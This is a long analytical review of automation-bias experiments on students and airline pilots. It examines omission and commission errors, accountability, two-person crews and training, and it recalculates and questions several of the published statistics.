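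This comparison is the strongest evidence from the Ames and Chicago experiments that an automated aid causes omission errors. The unaided students did the same dull task for the same length of time and caught nearly everything, so the events can't have been too hard to see, and boredom alone can't have caused the aided students' misses.

Skitka concludes that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compared the aid only with no help. A human assistant who pointed out 94 of the 100 events might have made the students just as inattentive. In that case the cause would be sharing the job, whether with a computer or a person.

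Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one followed none, nine followed five, and nine followed all six. If every student had been equally likely to follow any given false directive, only about three would have followed all six. How often students checked the instruments apparently ranged from fairly often to hardly at all.

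The NASA report's discussion wrongly gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, and the catalogue abstract of Skitka's report repeats the number. The students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's summary of the journal article gives error rates of 41% on unannounced events and 65% on false directives, which both match the averages in the NASA report. The 65% accuracy figure is therefore probably the commission error rate, reported in the wrong place.

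The aided students did not track significantly better than the unaided students, even though the AMA could have freed some of their attention for tracking. The two groups also rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort. But the effort questions asked whether students had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, not whether they had checked the AMA against the gauges, so a student who had stopped looking at the gauges could still truthfully report trying hard.

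*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both problems, finds that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The W/PANES tracking task competes for attention in this way. It may explain why students relied so heavily on the aid once they had it, but it cannot by itself explain why one group missed far more than the other, because both groups had to track.

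### What the aid gained and lost

Aviation Today reported the error rates on the planted failures but left out the other 88 events, where the aid helped. The students with the aid scored higher over the whole session.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Unannounced | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
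| False directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka gives the scores for ordinary events and the totals. The scores for unannounced events, and the aided students' score for false directives, can be calculated from the average numbers of errors. Skitka does not give the unaided students' score on the six events for which the aided students received false directives, but given the total, it must be about six out of six.

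The unaided students' perfect score is fair if nothing was happening on the gauges or the map at those moments, because doing nothing was then correct. But if some of those moments were real events, such as three gauges in the red, the students would probably have got some wrong, as they did on ordinary events, and the table would exaggerate the harm done by the false directives.

With the aid, participants therefore responded correctly to about 11 more ordinary events, but to about two fewer unannounced events and four fewer events with false directives, a net gain of five. This net gain is much less certain than the effect on misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.4 events, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

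The aid may have helped students mainly by telling them which button to press. Aided students responded correctly to 94% of ordinary events, compared with 82% for unaided students. But the unaided students responded in some way 97% of the time to the six events on which misses counted. If those six were typical, the unaided students usually noticed events but often responded incorrectly. The six are a small sample, though, and they may have been easier to notice because they included a larger share of map events than the session as a whole.

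The aided students would have got about 95 events right instead of 89 if they had kept their score on ordinary events and matched the unaided group on the other 12. Skitka points out that their actual score was almost the same as the reliability of the AMA, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. A student who obeyed every message and did nothing otherwise would also have scored 88. The real students caught more than half of the unannounced events and made some errors on the ordinary ones, but their checking added very little to their total.

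### When the aid would stop helping

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the AMA could become before students would do better without it. On each ordinary event, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 0.127 (11.18 / 88). On each failure, it lowered the chance by an average of about 0.515 (6.18 / 12), with failures split equally between missing announcements and false directives. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the gains and losses balance when:

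0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.515 × *f*

*f* = 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.515) ≈ 0.20

With an equal mix of missing announcements and false directives, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. That threshold would be about 25% if every failure were a missing announcement and about 16% if every failure were a false directive, because false directives hurt the students' performance more. Sampling error in the gain on ordinary events alone puts the equal-mix estimate anywhere from about 13% to 25%.

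These figures all assume that students would behave the same way however often the aid failed, which is unlikely to be exactly true. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, which would move the break-even point above 20%. But it also warns that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

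Skitka's students seem to have adjusted too little. On average they estimated that the AMA announced only 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the aid failed on more than a third of events, far beyond the break-even point. Students who believed this had good reason to keep watching the gauges. But they gave their estimates after the session and may have formed them too late to change how they worked.

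The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. At the reliability in the experiment, the aid's benefit disappears once an error on one of the 12 failures does about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event (11.18 / 6.18). The ratio could easily be far higher in a cockpit, where a late radio call is usually a nuisance but shutting down a working engine removes a large part of the aircraft's thrust.

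### Trust and offloaded responsibility

Skitka also correlated the aided students' errors with their answers to a questionnaire after the session. Students who agreed that the AMA let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed that the AMA helped them respond more accurately also made more of both (0.44 and 0.59, respectively).

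The correlation of 0.66 is strong and accounts for about 44% of the variation between students in commission errors. With 39 students, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.81. Its interpretation is less clear. A student who decided at the start to leave the monitoring to the AMA would make more errors and later report having offloaded responsibility. But a student who had followed the messages for an hour without making that decision might give the same answer to describe what had happened.

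Skitka's text contradicts her table on how perceived reliability related to errors. In the text, the students who thought the AMA most reliable made the fewest errors, and Skitka calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". In the table, students who thought the AMA failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Their estimates of how often it missed events correlated at −0.32 with omission errors and −0.28 with commission errors, and their estimates of how often it gave wrong directives correlated at −0.35 and −0.44.

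The table is probably right, because the questionnaire asked students how often the AMA failed, and the text appears to treat a high answer as high perceived reliability. The table's labels also remove the contradiction, since we would expect more errors from students who trusted the aid more, relied on it for accuracy or left the monitoring to it.

Even so, the correlations are weak evidence that trust caused the errors. Students who checked the gauges often would make fewer errors and also notice more of the AMA's failures, so careful checking could explain both their low error rate and their low opinion of the aid. The experimenters could have tested whether trust comes first by asking students for their estimates before the session, or by telling different groups different things about the AMA's reliability.

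### From students to pilots

The experiment did not include aircrews, although Aviation Today opened its account with a warning that automated cockpits can lull them into a false sense of security. The experiment adds causal evidence to the pilot study by suggesting that people who can detect an event on their own may miss it when they have an aid that usually announces it. This makes it more plausible that automation also caused some of the pilots' misses.

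The pattern also appears outside W/PANES. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes a similar comparison using software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support from the software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants also missed more errors than in a control condition without the software. Prescribing requires specialist knowledge, unlike watching a gauge for a red zone, so the effect is not limited to tasks as simple as Skitka's.

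The 52-point difference between the students' 3% baseline and the pilots' 55% is not a reliable measure of automation's effect. A gauge in a red zone looks abnormal, but a wrong altitude in the autopilot looks like any other altitude, so the pilot can detect the error only by remembering or looking up what the controller said. Pilots without automation would probably miss more than 3% of such errors. They would also have to enter and follow the clearances themselves, which could lead to new mistakes.

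Other differences could make pilots either more or less likely than the students to check their instruments. Pilots have years of training in scanning instruments, while the students had ten minutes of practice, so pilots may be better at keeping up their checks. But the AMA failed 12 times in just over an hour, which regularly reminded students who looked at the gauges that it could be wrong. Cockpit automation fails much less often, so a pilot may go for months without seeing a false directive and could well check less as a result.

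The results on false directives are even harder to apply to airline pilots. Students who obeyed a false directive did so without checking instruments that the experimenters had guaranteed were accurate, which saved them perhaps a second. A pilot who sees a fire message has no such guarantee and may fear the consequences of waiting.

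## Making pilots and students accountable for their decisions

In Skitka's comparison, students who said the AMA let them offload responsibility also made more errors. If people stop checking because they have handed the job to a computer, expecting to have to justify their performance to others might get them to check again. The Ames and Chicago researchers tested this form of accountability and found that it reduced the students' errors but had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

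### Why accountability might help

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on how people work with automation, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to someone who matters. A captain alone in a simulator is still responsible for the flight, but may not expect anyone to ask why they didn't check a particular reading.

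The case for accountability came from social psychology experiments that did not involve automation, mostly by Philip Tetlock in the 1980s. According to Wilkins's summary, people who expected to justify a judgement gave less weight to the information they had received first and were less likely to explain someone's behaviour by character while neglecting the situation. Tetlock and Kim found in 1987 that accountable people processed information more thoroughly and more self-critically.

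The result on first information seems the most relevant to a cockpit, where an alert often reaches the pilot before any other sign of a fault. Participants in experiments on first impressions normally receive all the evidence, with only its order varied, but a pilot has to look for further evidence after the alert. Accountability would therefore have to make pilots look for information as well as weigh it better.

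Accountability doesn't help equally in all circumstances. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found the largest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would be accountable, and did not know their audience's views. Someone who learns afterwards can only defend a decision already made, while people who know what the audience wants to hear can simply give it that answer. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a similar point in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, about managers who take advice from people and algorithms. They write that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

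Mosier and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that nobody had yet established how far these benefits extended from judgements to performance. Accountability can motivate people to try harder, but it doesn't give them more time or attention. A person judging a written case can reread it before answering, while someone monitoring gauges has to keep looking for an hour, often while doing something else, and may have nothing to reconsider after missing an event.

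### Imposed and felt accountability in pilots

In the experiment with misloaded clearances and a false engine fire, the researchers made some of the 25 pilots accountable for their decisions and compared their performance with that of the others. They found no significant difference.

Virtually all the pilots, accountable or not, shut down the engine, so accountability cannot have done much to prevent that error. If 12 pilots were in the accountable group and all of them shut it down, the 95% confidence interval for their shutdown rate would be about 74% to 100%. If one of the 12 left it running, the lower end would fall to about 62%. In either case, most similar pilots would probably still shut down the engine even if they expected to have to explain their decisions.

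The researchers then regrouped the pilots by whether they reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. Those who did were significantly more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors.

Even the pilots who felt accountable nearly all shut down the engine, so the difference in errors must lie mainly in the failures that triggered no alert. Pilots who feel accountable may therefore be more likely to notice a wrong altitude or radio frequency, but there is little sign that feeling accountable protects them from a false fire message.

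It is also much weaker evidence than the comparison the researchers had planned. Random assignment should spread careful and careless pilots roughly evenly between groups, but pilots grouped by their answers to a question may differ in many other ways. A careful pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checks.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 10 of the 25 pilots are careful and each miss one of the three unannounced failures, while the other 15 each miss two. Together they miss 40 of 75, or 53%, close to the actual rate. Now suppose nine of the careful pilots and four of the others say that they feel accountable:

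| Pilots | Careful | Less careful | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they feel accountable | 9 | 4 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Do not say so | 1 | 11 | 23 of 36 (64%) |

In the example, the pilots who feel accountable miss far fewer failures, but the feeling does not affect how many failures anyone misses. Making the other 12 pilots feel accountable would therefore not change their error rate.

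The pilots' performance could also have affected how accountable they said they felt, rather than the reverse. If they described their sense of accountability after the flight, those who remembered catching a fault had more reason to call themselves accountable than those who had neglected the instruments. The same pilots had reported signs of an engine fire that never appeared, so their accounts of their own thinking call for some caution.

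The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data (post hoc), which increases the risk of a chance finding because a questionnaire offers many ways to divide the same people. If a researcher tests ten independent questions that have no real connection with errors, the probability that at least one gives a significant result at the 0.05 level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The result for felt accountability is probably not just luck, since Mosier and colleagues reported the same pattern in students. But the second sample does not show that feeling accountable reduces errors, because students who are more careful could also feel more accountable.

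### Students who had to answer for accuracy

The student experiment gives better evidence that accountability can change behaviour. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*. Students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites the experiment as showing that both omission and commission errors fell.

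Accountability for either accuracy or overall performance gave students a reason to check the gauges and the map. Students accountable for accuracy needed to know whether the AMA's messages were right, while those accountable for overall performance also had to keep up the tracking task but couldn't safely ignore the events. Accountability for tracking alone would give students no such reason, and could even encourage them to leave the gauges to the AMA. Telling people that they are accountable is therefore not enough without specifying what they are accountable for.

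According to Skitka, students learned from the group's standard instructions that they could verify the AMA's directives, but not that they had to. Accountability could therefore work by giving them a motive to use an easy and reliable check.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe accountability as pressure to attend to more information and to combine it in more complex ways. That wording assumes part of what the experiment had to show. An accountable student might make fewer errors either because they check more often or because they try harder at everything. If accountability works only through general effort, its effect may not last through a long shift. Wilkins points out that most of the experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

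A later experiment with a different task provides some support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task that involved identifying targets with help from an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and only some of the students were accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

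This fits the idea that accountable people rely less on a poor aid. However, each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, if the groups were equal. It is also unclear why the difference disappeared. Accountable students may have caught more of the 60% aid's mistakes, which would suggest that accountability improves performance overall, or they may have rejected correct advice from the 80% aid, which would suggest the opposite.

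Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. He notes that a researcher filled that role in the earlier studies, which could have made participants more compliant. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data.

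The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in the partner's score, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. The pilot result was almost the reverse, since the imposed condition made no significant difference but the pilots' reported feelings were related to what they did. Wilkins's question may have been a poor measure, since a person can feel very accountable and still feel unprepared for the interview.

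Wilkins's instructions also changed more than accountability. Someone who hears that nobody is collecting data may conclude that the game is pointless. It would have been fairer to tell the control group that the researchers were recording its results but would not ask anyone to explain them. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. He compared the groups on 11 measures, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

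### What the 1996 abstracts left out

The conference reports gave a much more encouraging picture than the later pilot paper. Mosier and colleagues set out in 1996 to determine how "accountability pressures" affected students and commercial pilots. Their abstract reports only that, in both studies, participants who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. It does not mention whether the pressure the experimenters applied made any difference.

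Burdick and colleagues went further that August by presenting accountability in two samples as a "debiasing" intervention, which is something a researcher or an airline does to people. Yet the result in their abstract is again about people who perceived themselves as accountable, this time for their accuracy or performance. A reader would reasonably conclude that the intervention had worked in both groups.

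The abstract of the 1998 pilot paper first reports that imposed accountability had no significant effect. It then reports the benefit of felt accountability and labels that analysis post hoc. These were probably the same pilots as in 1996. If so, the later abstract corrects the impression left by the earlier ones without contradicting anything in them.

The researchers may not have finished analyzing the pilots' data when they submitted the conference abstracts, and an abstract has little room for every result. But the omission matters because an airline might use the finding. An airline can tell its pilots that they will have to explain their use of automation, but it can't directly make them feel accountable. In the only evidence on pilots, the experimenters' attempt to do so did not significantly improve performance.

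### Why pilots and students might differ

Airline pilots may feel accountable before an experimenter says anything. They take regular simulator checks, their aircraft carry flight recorders, and a serious mistake can end a career. Students doing a computer task for course credit have much less at stake, so an instruction to justify their performance would be a bigger change for them.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The pilots did not all feel fully accountable, since the researchers were able to compare those who did with those who did not. The pilots also missed about 55% of the unannounced failures, so whatever accountability they brought from their jobs did not make them check reliably. Perhaps they felt accountable for flying the aircraft safely but not for comparing each clearance with what the computer had loaded. An airline examiner would normally notice unsafe flying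 more readily than a skipped comparison.

The manipulation may also have been too weak. A researcher has less authority over an airline captain than over a student, and a poor performance in a research simulator has few consequences for a pilot's job. Comparing how accountable the pilots in each group reported feeling would help test this explanation. If the accountable group felt no more accountable than the others, the experiment could not show whether accountability reduces errors. If they did feel more accountable but made just as many errors, the case for a causal effect would be much weaker.

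The small sample is a sufficient explanation for the lack of a significant effect on omission errors. Suppose the 25 pilots formed groups of 12 and 13, and each pilot had an independent 55% chance of missing each of three failures. The standard deviation of the number missed per pilot would be:

√(3 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.86

For an 80% chance of a significant result, two groups of this size have to differ by about 1.17 standard deviations:

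1.17 × 0.86 ≈ 1.0 failure per pilot

For the experiment to be likely to detect a benefit, accountability would have had to lower the miss rate by about 34 percentage points, for example from 72% to 38%. If it had cut misses by a third, from 66% to 44%, the experiment would have detected the benefit less than half the time. These figures are optimistic because one pilot's misses are probably not independent, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

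The omission data therefore do not show that pilots and students respond differently to accountability. The same underlying effect could produce a significant result in one sample and a nonsignificant result in the other. To show a difference, the researchers would have to compare the two effect sizes directly, which is difficult when the tasks are so different.

Sample size is a poor explanation for the engine shutdowns, because almost every pilot made the same choice. The two tasks may differ in which choice is easiest to justify. An accountable student has no good defence for following a false directive, because the experimenters have said that the gauges are always right. A pilot who shuts down an engine after a fire warning can point to the warning, while one who wrongly leaves it running has to explain why the aircraft burned. If pilots expect their audience to prefer prompt action,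 accountability could strengthen their reasons for shutting down the engine.

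## Two-person crews compared with one person

An airliner carries two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes, but nearly all the early experiments on automation bias tested people working alone. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs of students did no better than individual students. A parallel study at Ames tested two-person airline crews in the mini-ACFS but had no group of pilots flying alone.

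### Two opposite predictions

The argument for a second person is that a crew misses an event only if both members miss it. If each person independently catches half of the events, a pair should catch three-quarters of them. A second person also gives the crew another chance to notice that a directive conflicts with the gauges.

A second crew member's presence might also change how the first person works. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment in which 93% of people thought of more word associations with others present than alone. Later studies found that company could also make performance worse, especially on unfamiliar or complex tasks. In 1965, the psychologist Robert Zajonc explained both results by proposing that other people's presence strengthens whatever response a person is most inclined to make.

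Skitka reasons that if people monitoring a display are most inclined to watch the instruments and respond correctly, a partner should make them more vigilant. That is a big assumption, because students in her first experiment followed 65% of the AMA's false directives. Many may have been more inclined to press whatever button the AMA named. According to Zajonc's theory, a partner would then increase their errors.

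Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it, is another reason a partner could do harm. Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. People in groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a computer screen for brief flashes, a task much closer to monitoring a cockpit.

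### Pilots, co-pilots and multiplication problems

The Chicago experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Each pair produced one set of responses, so the researchers had 96 scores. The students did the same W/PANES task as before, with the AMA always present. They completed four trials instead of eight, but still faced six unannounced events and six false directives. If each trial had the usual 12 or 13 events, the AMA failed on about 24% of events, twice the rate in the first experiment.

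In each pair, the experimenters randomly chose one student as the pilot, who did the tracking task and pressed all the buttons. The other student, the co-pilot, helped watch the gauges and the map. Co-pilots also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which simulated the workload of navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

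On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six false directives (54%). Crew size had no significant effect on either kind of error.

These averages are more reliable than some of the other figures in the NASA report. Skitka writes that 51% of participants made at least one omission error and that fewer than 30% made three or more. For both percentages to be right with an average of 1.85, the standard deviation must be at least about 2.06, but she reports 1.81.

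### What two independent monitors would achieve

The averages give a benchmark for how much a second person could help. Suppose that a lone student misses 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and that two partners each watch as carefully as that student and miss events independently of each other:

Chance that one person misses an event = 1.85 / 6 ≈ 0.308

Chance that both miss it = 0.308² ≈ 0.095

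Expected misses per pair = 6 × 0.095 ≈ 0.6

The pair would miss about 0.6 events, roughly 1.3 fewer than the individual. This is an approximation, because 1.85 is the average for pairs and individuals combined. If the two groups had differed as independence predicts, that average would mean about 2.6 misses for individuals and 1.1 for pairs, a gap of 1.5.

The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of finding a gap of that size. With 48 scores in each group and a standard deviation of 1.81, the difference that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is:

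2.8 × 1.81 × √(2 / 48) ≈ 1.0 error

A true gap of 1.3 would have produced a significant result more than 90% of the time. There was no significant result, which is fairly strong evidence that the co-pilots did not act as full, independent monitors.

If co-pilots had caught a quarter of the events their pilots missed, pairs would have averaged about 0.46 fewer misses than individuals. The experiment had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference. An airline would probably value a second pilot who caught that many misses, so the finding of no significant difference is a poor basis for saying that crews are no better than individuals.

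Social loafing could explain why the pairs fell short of the benchmark, but it would have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second person. If partners miss events independently, each would have to miss about 55% of them, up from 31% for a student working alone, before the pair did no better than one student (√0.308 ≈ 0.55).

There are other possible explanations in the co-pilot's job. A co-pilot multiplying two-digit numbers couldn't watch the gauges all the time, even when trying hard. A co-pilot who spotted a problem had to tell the pilot, who then had to find and press the right button before the gauge reset itself. The pilot might also have found the conversation distracting.

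Some events may also have been harder to notice than others, in which case even two conscientious partners would tend to miss the same ones. If students miss three of the events 50% of the time and the other three 12% of the time, the average is still 31%, but a pair should miss about 0.8 events rather than 0.6. This makes the 0.6 benchmark somewhat too low, but not by enough to explain the result.

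For false directives, the same calculation gives an expected 1.8 or so errors for pairs, compared with 3.25 for an individual. The benchmark suits these errors less well because the pilot could follow the AMA's directive and press the button before the co-pilot had looked up. A second person can prevent a commission error only if the first person waits. Airline crews must agree before shutting down an engine, but the student pairs had no such rule.

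### Direct evidence of loafing

The Chicago experiment did not measure how often each partner looked at the instruments, so it could not show whether anyone loafed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments that measured this more directly. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance, while others expected feedback on their individual performance.

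Participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even when the researchers combined the partners' results, these teams did not outperform individuals. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did outperform individuals.

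A 25% drop in each partner's detections would not usually cancel the benefit of having two people. In the Chicago task, for example, a student who caught 69% of unannounced events alone would catch about 52% after such a drop. Two such partners, missing events independently, would together miss about 1.4 of the six events, compared with 1.85 for one student working alone. The drop would cancel the benefit completely only if people working alone caught about 89% of failures. Otherwise, the partners in the 2018 experiments probably tended to miss the same failures, or the teams had an advantage too small to detect.

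The Chicago result is reasonably consistent with this account. If the student pairs loafed as much as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reported, they would have had only a small advantage, which the experiment would probably have missed. The co-pilots also had more reason than most to loaf. Only the pilot pressed buttons, so nobody could tell from the data whether a co-pilot had been watching, but anyone could count the multiplication problems the co-pilot had solved.

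The crew experiment relates to the research on accountability because telling two people that they share responsibility for monitoring doesn't make either of them answerable for a particular miss. The later experiments suggest that giving each person feedback on their own monitoring can preserve the benefit of having a second person monitor, at least in a short laboratory task.

### Training and the word "Verify"

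The Chicago researchers also tested two remedies in the same experiment. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the AMA. The researchers also divided the crews among three kinds of training:

| Training | What students learned | False directives followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check the AMA's directives against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
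| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | They must check every directive; people over-rely on automated aids and make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid by checking directives and watching the instruments without a prompt | 2.59 |

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both correct and false directives, so it did not help students tell which ones to doubt. It also could not directly prevent omission errors, because when the AMA failed to announce an event, there was no message and therefore no prompt.

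Training significantly affected commission errors. Students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer false directives than those with normal training. Skitka reports that they also made significantly fewer commission errors than students who learned only that they must verify. She concludes that explaining the errors helped but telling students to verify did not.

Her published figures support only part of this conclusion. She reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and a value that high would be very strong evidence of an effect. But with 32 crews in each group, her means and standard deviations give an F of only about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). The variation between groups alone is about 12.6, so the report may give that number instead of F.

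After this recalculation, the difference of 1.25 errors between automation bias training and normal training is still significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.2. The difference of 0.72 errors between automation bias training and verification training is not significant, with an interval of about −0.2 to 1.6.

The automation bias training combined an explanation of the bias with the instruction to verify. Comparing it with normal training measures the effect of both together, and only the comparison with verification training shows what the explanation added. The explanation may have produced most of the benefit or hardly any. The instruction could also have helped on its own, since students who received only the instruction made 0.53 fewer commission errors than those with normal training, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.4.

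After the most complete training, students still followed 43% of the false directives, although they had heard about this exact error shortly before starting and could check each directive at a glance. They may also have learned from the training what the experimenters hoped to see, which could have improved their behaviour for one session without changing how they would use automation later.

None of the training significantly reduced omission errors. The normal and verification instructions dealt with checking directives, so there was little reason to expect them to help with events the AMA did not announce. The automation bias training did tell students to watch the instruments without a prompt, so its failure is more informative. Students who have learned to check directives get a reminder whenever one appears, but watching for unannounced events takes constant attention during the tracking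 task.

The published accounts differ on which type of error training about automation bias reduced. A 1998 abstract that summarises the student and pilot crew studies together says that the training reduced the students' omission errors. Skitka's report to NASA and the abstract of the 2000 Skitka article both say that it reduced commission errors and had no effect on omission errors.

The 1998 abstract is almost certainly wrong to say that training reduced omission errors. The report's averages for the three training groups combine to exactly 3.25, which is the overall average commission score. The average omission score was 1.85. The mistake is probably a slip of one word, but it would lead readers to think that training helps people notice what the automation has missed. The experiment found evidence only that training makes people less likely to obey false directives.

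### Airline crews in the mini-ACFS

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published the parallel study of professional crews in 2001. They also tested display changes and explicit training to verify the automation. The crews flew a control leg as well as the experimental legs, and they too faced a false engine fire.

The researchers concluded that the automation bias seen in people working alone persisted in crews, despite the training and the display changes. They reported that training about automation bias helped only the students.

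The Ames simulation had no one-person group, and Skitka gives this as the main reason for running the student experiment. The solo pilots compared with crews must therefore have come from other studies, most likely the earlier one in which 25 airline pilots flew the mini-ACFS alone. The control leg could not replace a one-person group, because it showed how the same crews performed under different conditions, not how either pilot would have performed alone.

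Comparing crews with pilots from an earlier study gives much weaker evidence than randomly assigning pilots to fly alone or in pairs. The two groups may have differed in experience or in how the researchers recruited them. The crew study also introduced training and display changes, so any difference between the crews and the lone pilots could result from those changes as well as from the second pilot.

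Automation bias could also have "persisted" in crews even if the second pilot greatly reduced errors. The lone pilots missed about 55% of the failures that triggered no alert. If two such pilots missed failures independently, a crew would miss about 30% (0.55² ≈ 0.30), which would still be automation bias in the researchers' sense. To show that the second pilot made no difference, the researchers would need to show that the crews' error rate stayed close to 55%.

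An experiment to test this would need just over 60 pilots, more than twice as many as in the study of pilots flying alone. With slightly more than 20 lone pilots and the same number of two-person crews, each facing three failures, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 55% to 30%. This estimate assumes that missing one failure doesn't make the same pilot or crew more likely to miss another. If it does, as seems likely, the experiment would need more pilots.

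The false engine fire would be a poor test of whether a second pilot helps. Nearly all the lone pilots shut down the engine. Even if the true rate for lone pilots were 92%, two pilots judging independently would both favour a shutdown about 85% of the time. The probability argument therefore implies a high shutdown rate among crews even without social loafing. In practice, the two pilots would not judge independently, because they see the same message at the same moment and have had similar training in how to respond.

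The best predictors of how crews performed on the experimental legs were their performance on the control leg and the importance of the event. The link to control-leg performance suggests that some crews were consistently better than others at this kind of work, which could come from the skill of one pilot, the habits of both or how well they worked together. These differences make it harder to detect the effects of a brief training session or a new prompt, unless researchers adjust for each crew's earlier performance.

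The effect of importance presumably means that crews caught serious failures more often than minor ones. If so, their misses partly reflected their priorities. A crew that leaves a wrong radio frequency uncorrected while dealing with the aircraft's altitude has made an omission error, but may have used its time sensibly. The effect of importance also makes the comparison with lone pilots less certain, because each study's average error rate depends on how many serious and minor failures the researchers planted.

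Phantom memory, the false recall of signs confirming a fire, also occurred in two-person crews. Each pilot could have corrected the other's account, but talking about the fire could also have spread the error, if one pilot mentioned a high temperature and the other later remembered seeing it. Comparing the pilots' accounts with a recording of their conversation would help show whether this happened. If both remembered the same false sign after one had mentioned it, the memory probably spread through conversation, whereas different false signs would suggest that each pilot had formed the memory independently.

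## Why people followed false directives

People who followed a false directive may not have looked at the other readings, or may have looked and given them too little weight. They may have preferred doing something to doing nothing. It may also have been reasonable to follow a usually reliable warning, even though it was false this time. Skitka ran three studies with written scenarios to choose among these explanations, and concluded that people mostly fail to look. Her evidence for this is stronger for students doing a desktop task than for pilots.

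### What each explanation predicts

Skitka calls the failure to look at other information "short-circuited analysis". The person acts on the directive before gathering anything else, so the error is a lapse in monitoring, much like an omission error. If this is the whole cause, people should stop favouring the computer once they have seen the readings that contradict it.

Someone who discounts the other readings looks at them but trusts the computer more than its record warrants. They are likely to favour the computer even when the other readings are just as easy to see. Skitka thought this habit would be very hard to correct. A clearer display or a reminder to check would only give the person information they already had.

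In the earlier experiments, the automation always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something different. A person who preferred acting to waiting could therefore have made commission errors without any special trust in the automation. Reversing the roles would test this. If the gauges indicate a problem and the computer reports none, a person with that preference should follow the gauges.

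If compliance is reasonable, people should comply more often when the warning is usually right and when ignoring a real problem would be disastrous, and less often when acting on a false warning would do serious harm. A single error is weak evidence that compliance was unreasonable, because anyone who responds to imperfect warnings will sometimes respond to a false one.

Several of these causes can operate at once. A pilot who thinks fire warnings are nearly always right and fears the consequences of waiting has less reason to check the gauges.

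### Three decisions on paper

Skitka borrowed her method from research on biases in judgement. In one well-known example, two travellers miss their flights, one by half an hour and the other by three minutes. Although their loss is the same, many people say the second will feel worse. Skitka reasoned that it would be similar evidence of bias if people knew exactly how reliable a computer and a set of gauges were, and still favoured the computer when the gauges were more reliable.

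In the aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined being airline pilots who heard a bang, smelled smoke and found the aircraft hard to handle. The computer displayed a message that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka modelled this conflict on the bird-strike emergency in the checklist study.

The experimenters first checked that each student understood what the two sources recommended. The student then decided which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the problem. The computer was correct 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and so were the gauges. The nearest airport was either close or far away. (Skitka's report sometimes gives the highest reliability as 99%, but her description of the questions uses 90%.)

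Each choice scored +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Because each level of reliability occurred equally often for both sources, a student with no preference for either should average about zero.

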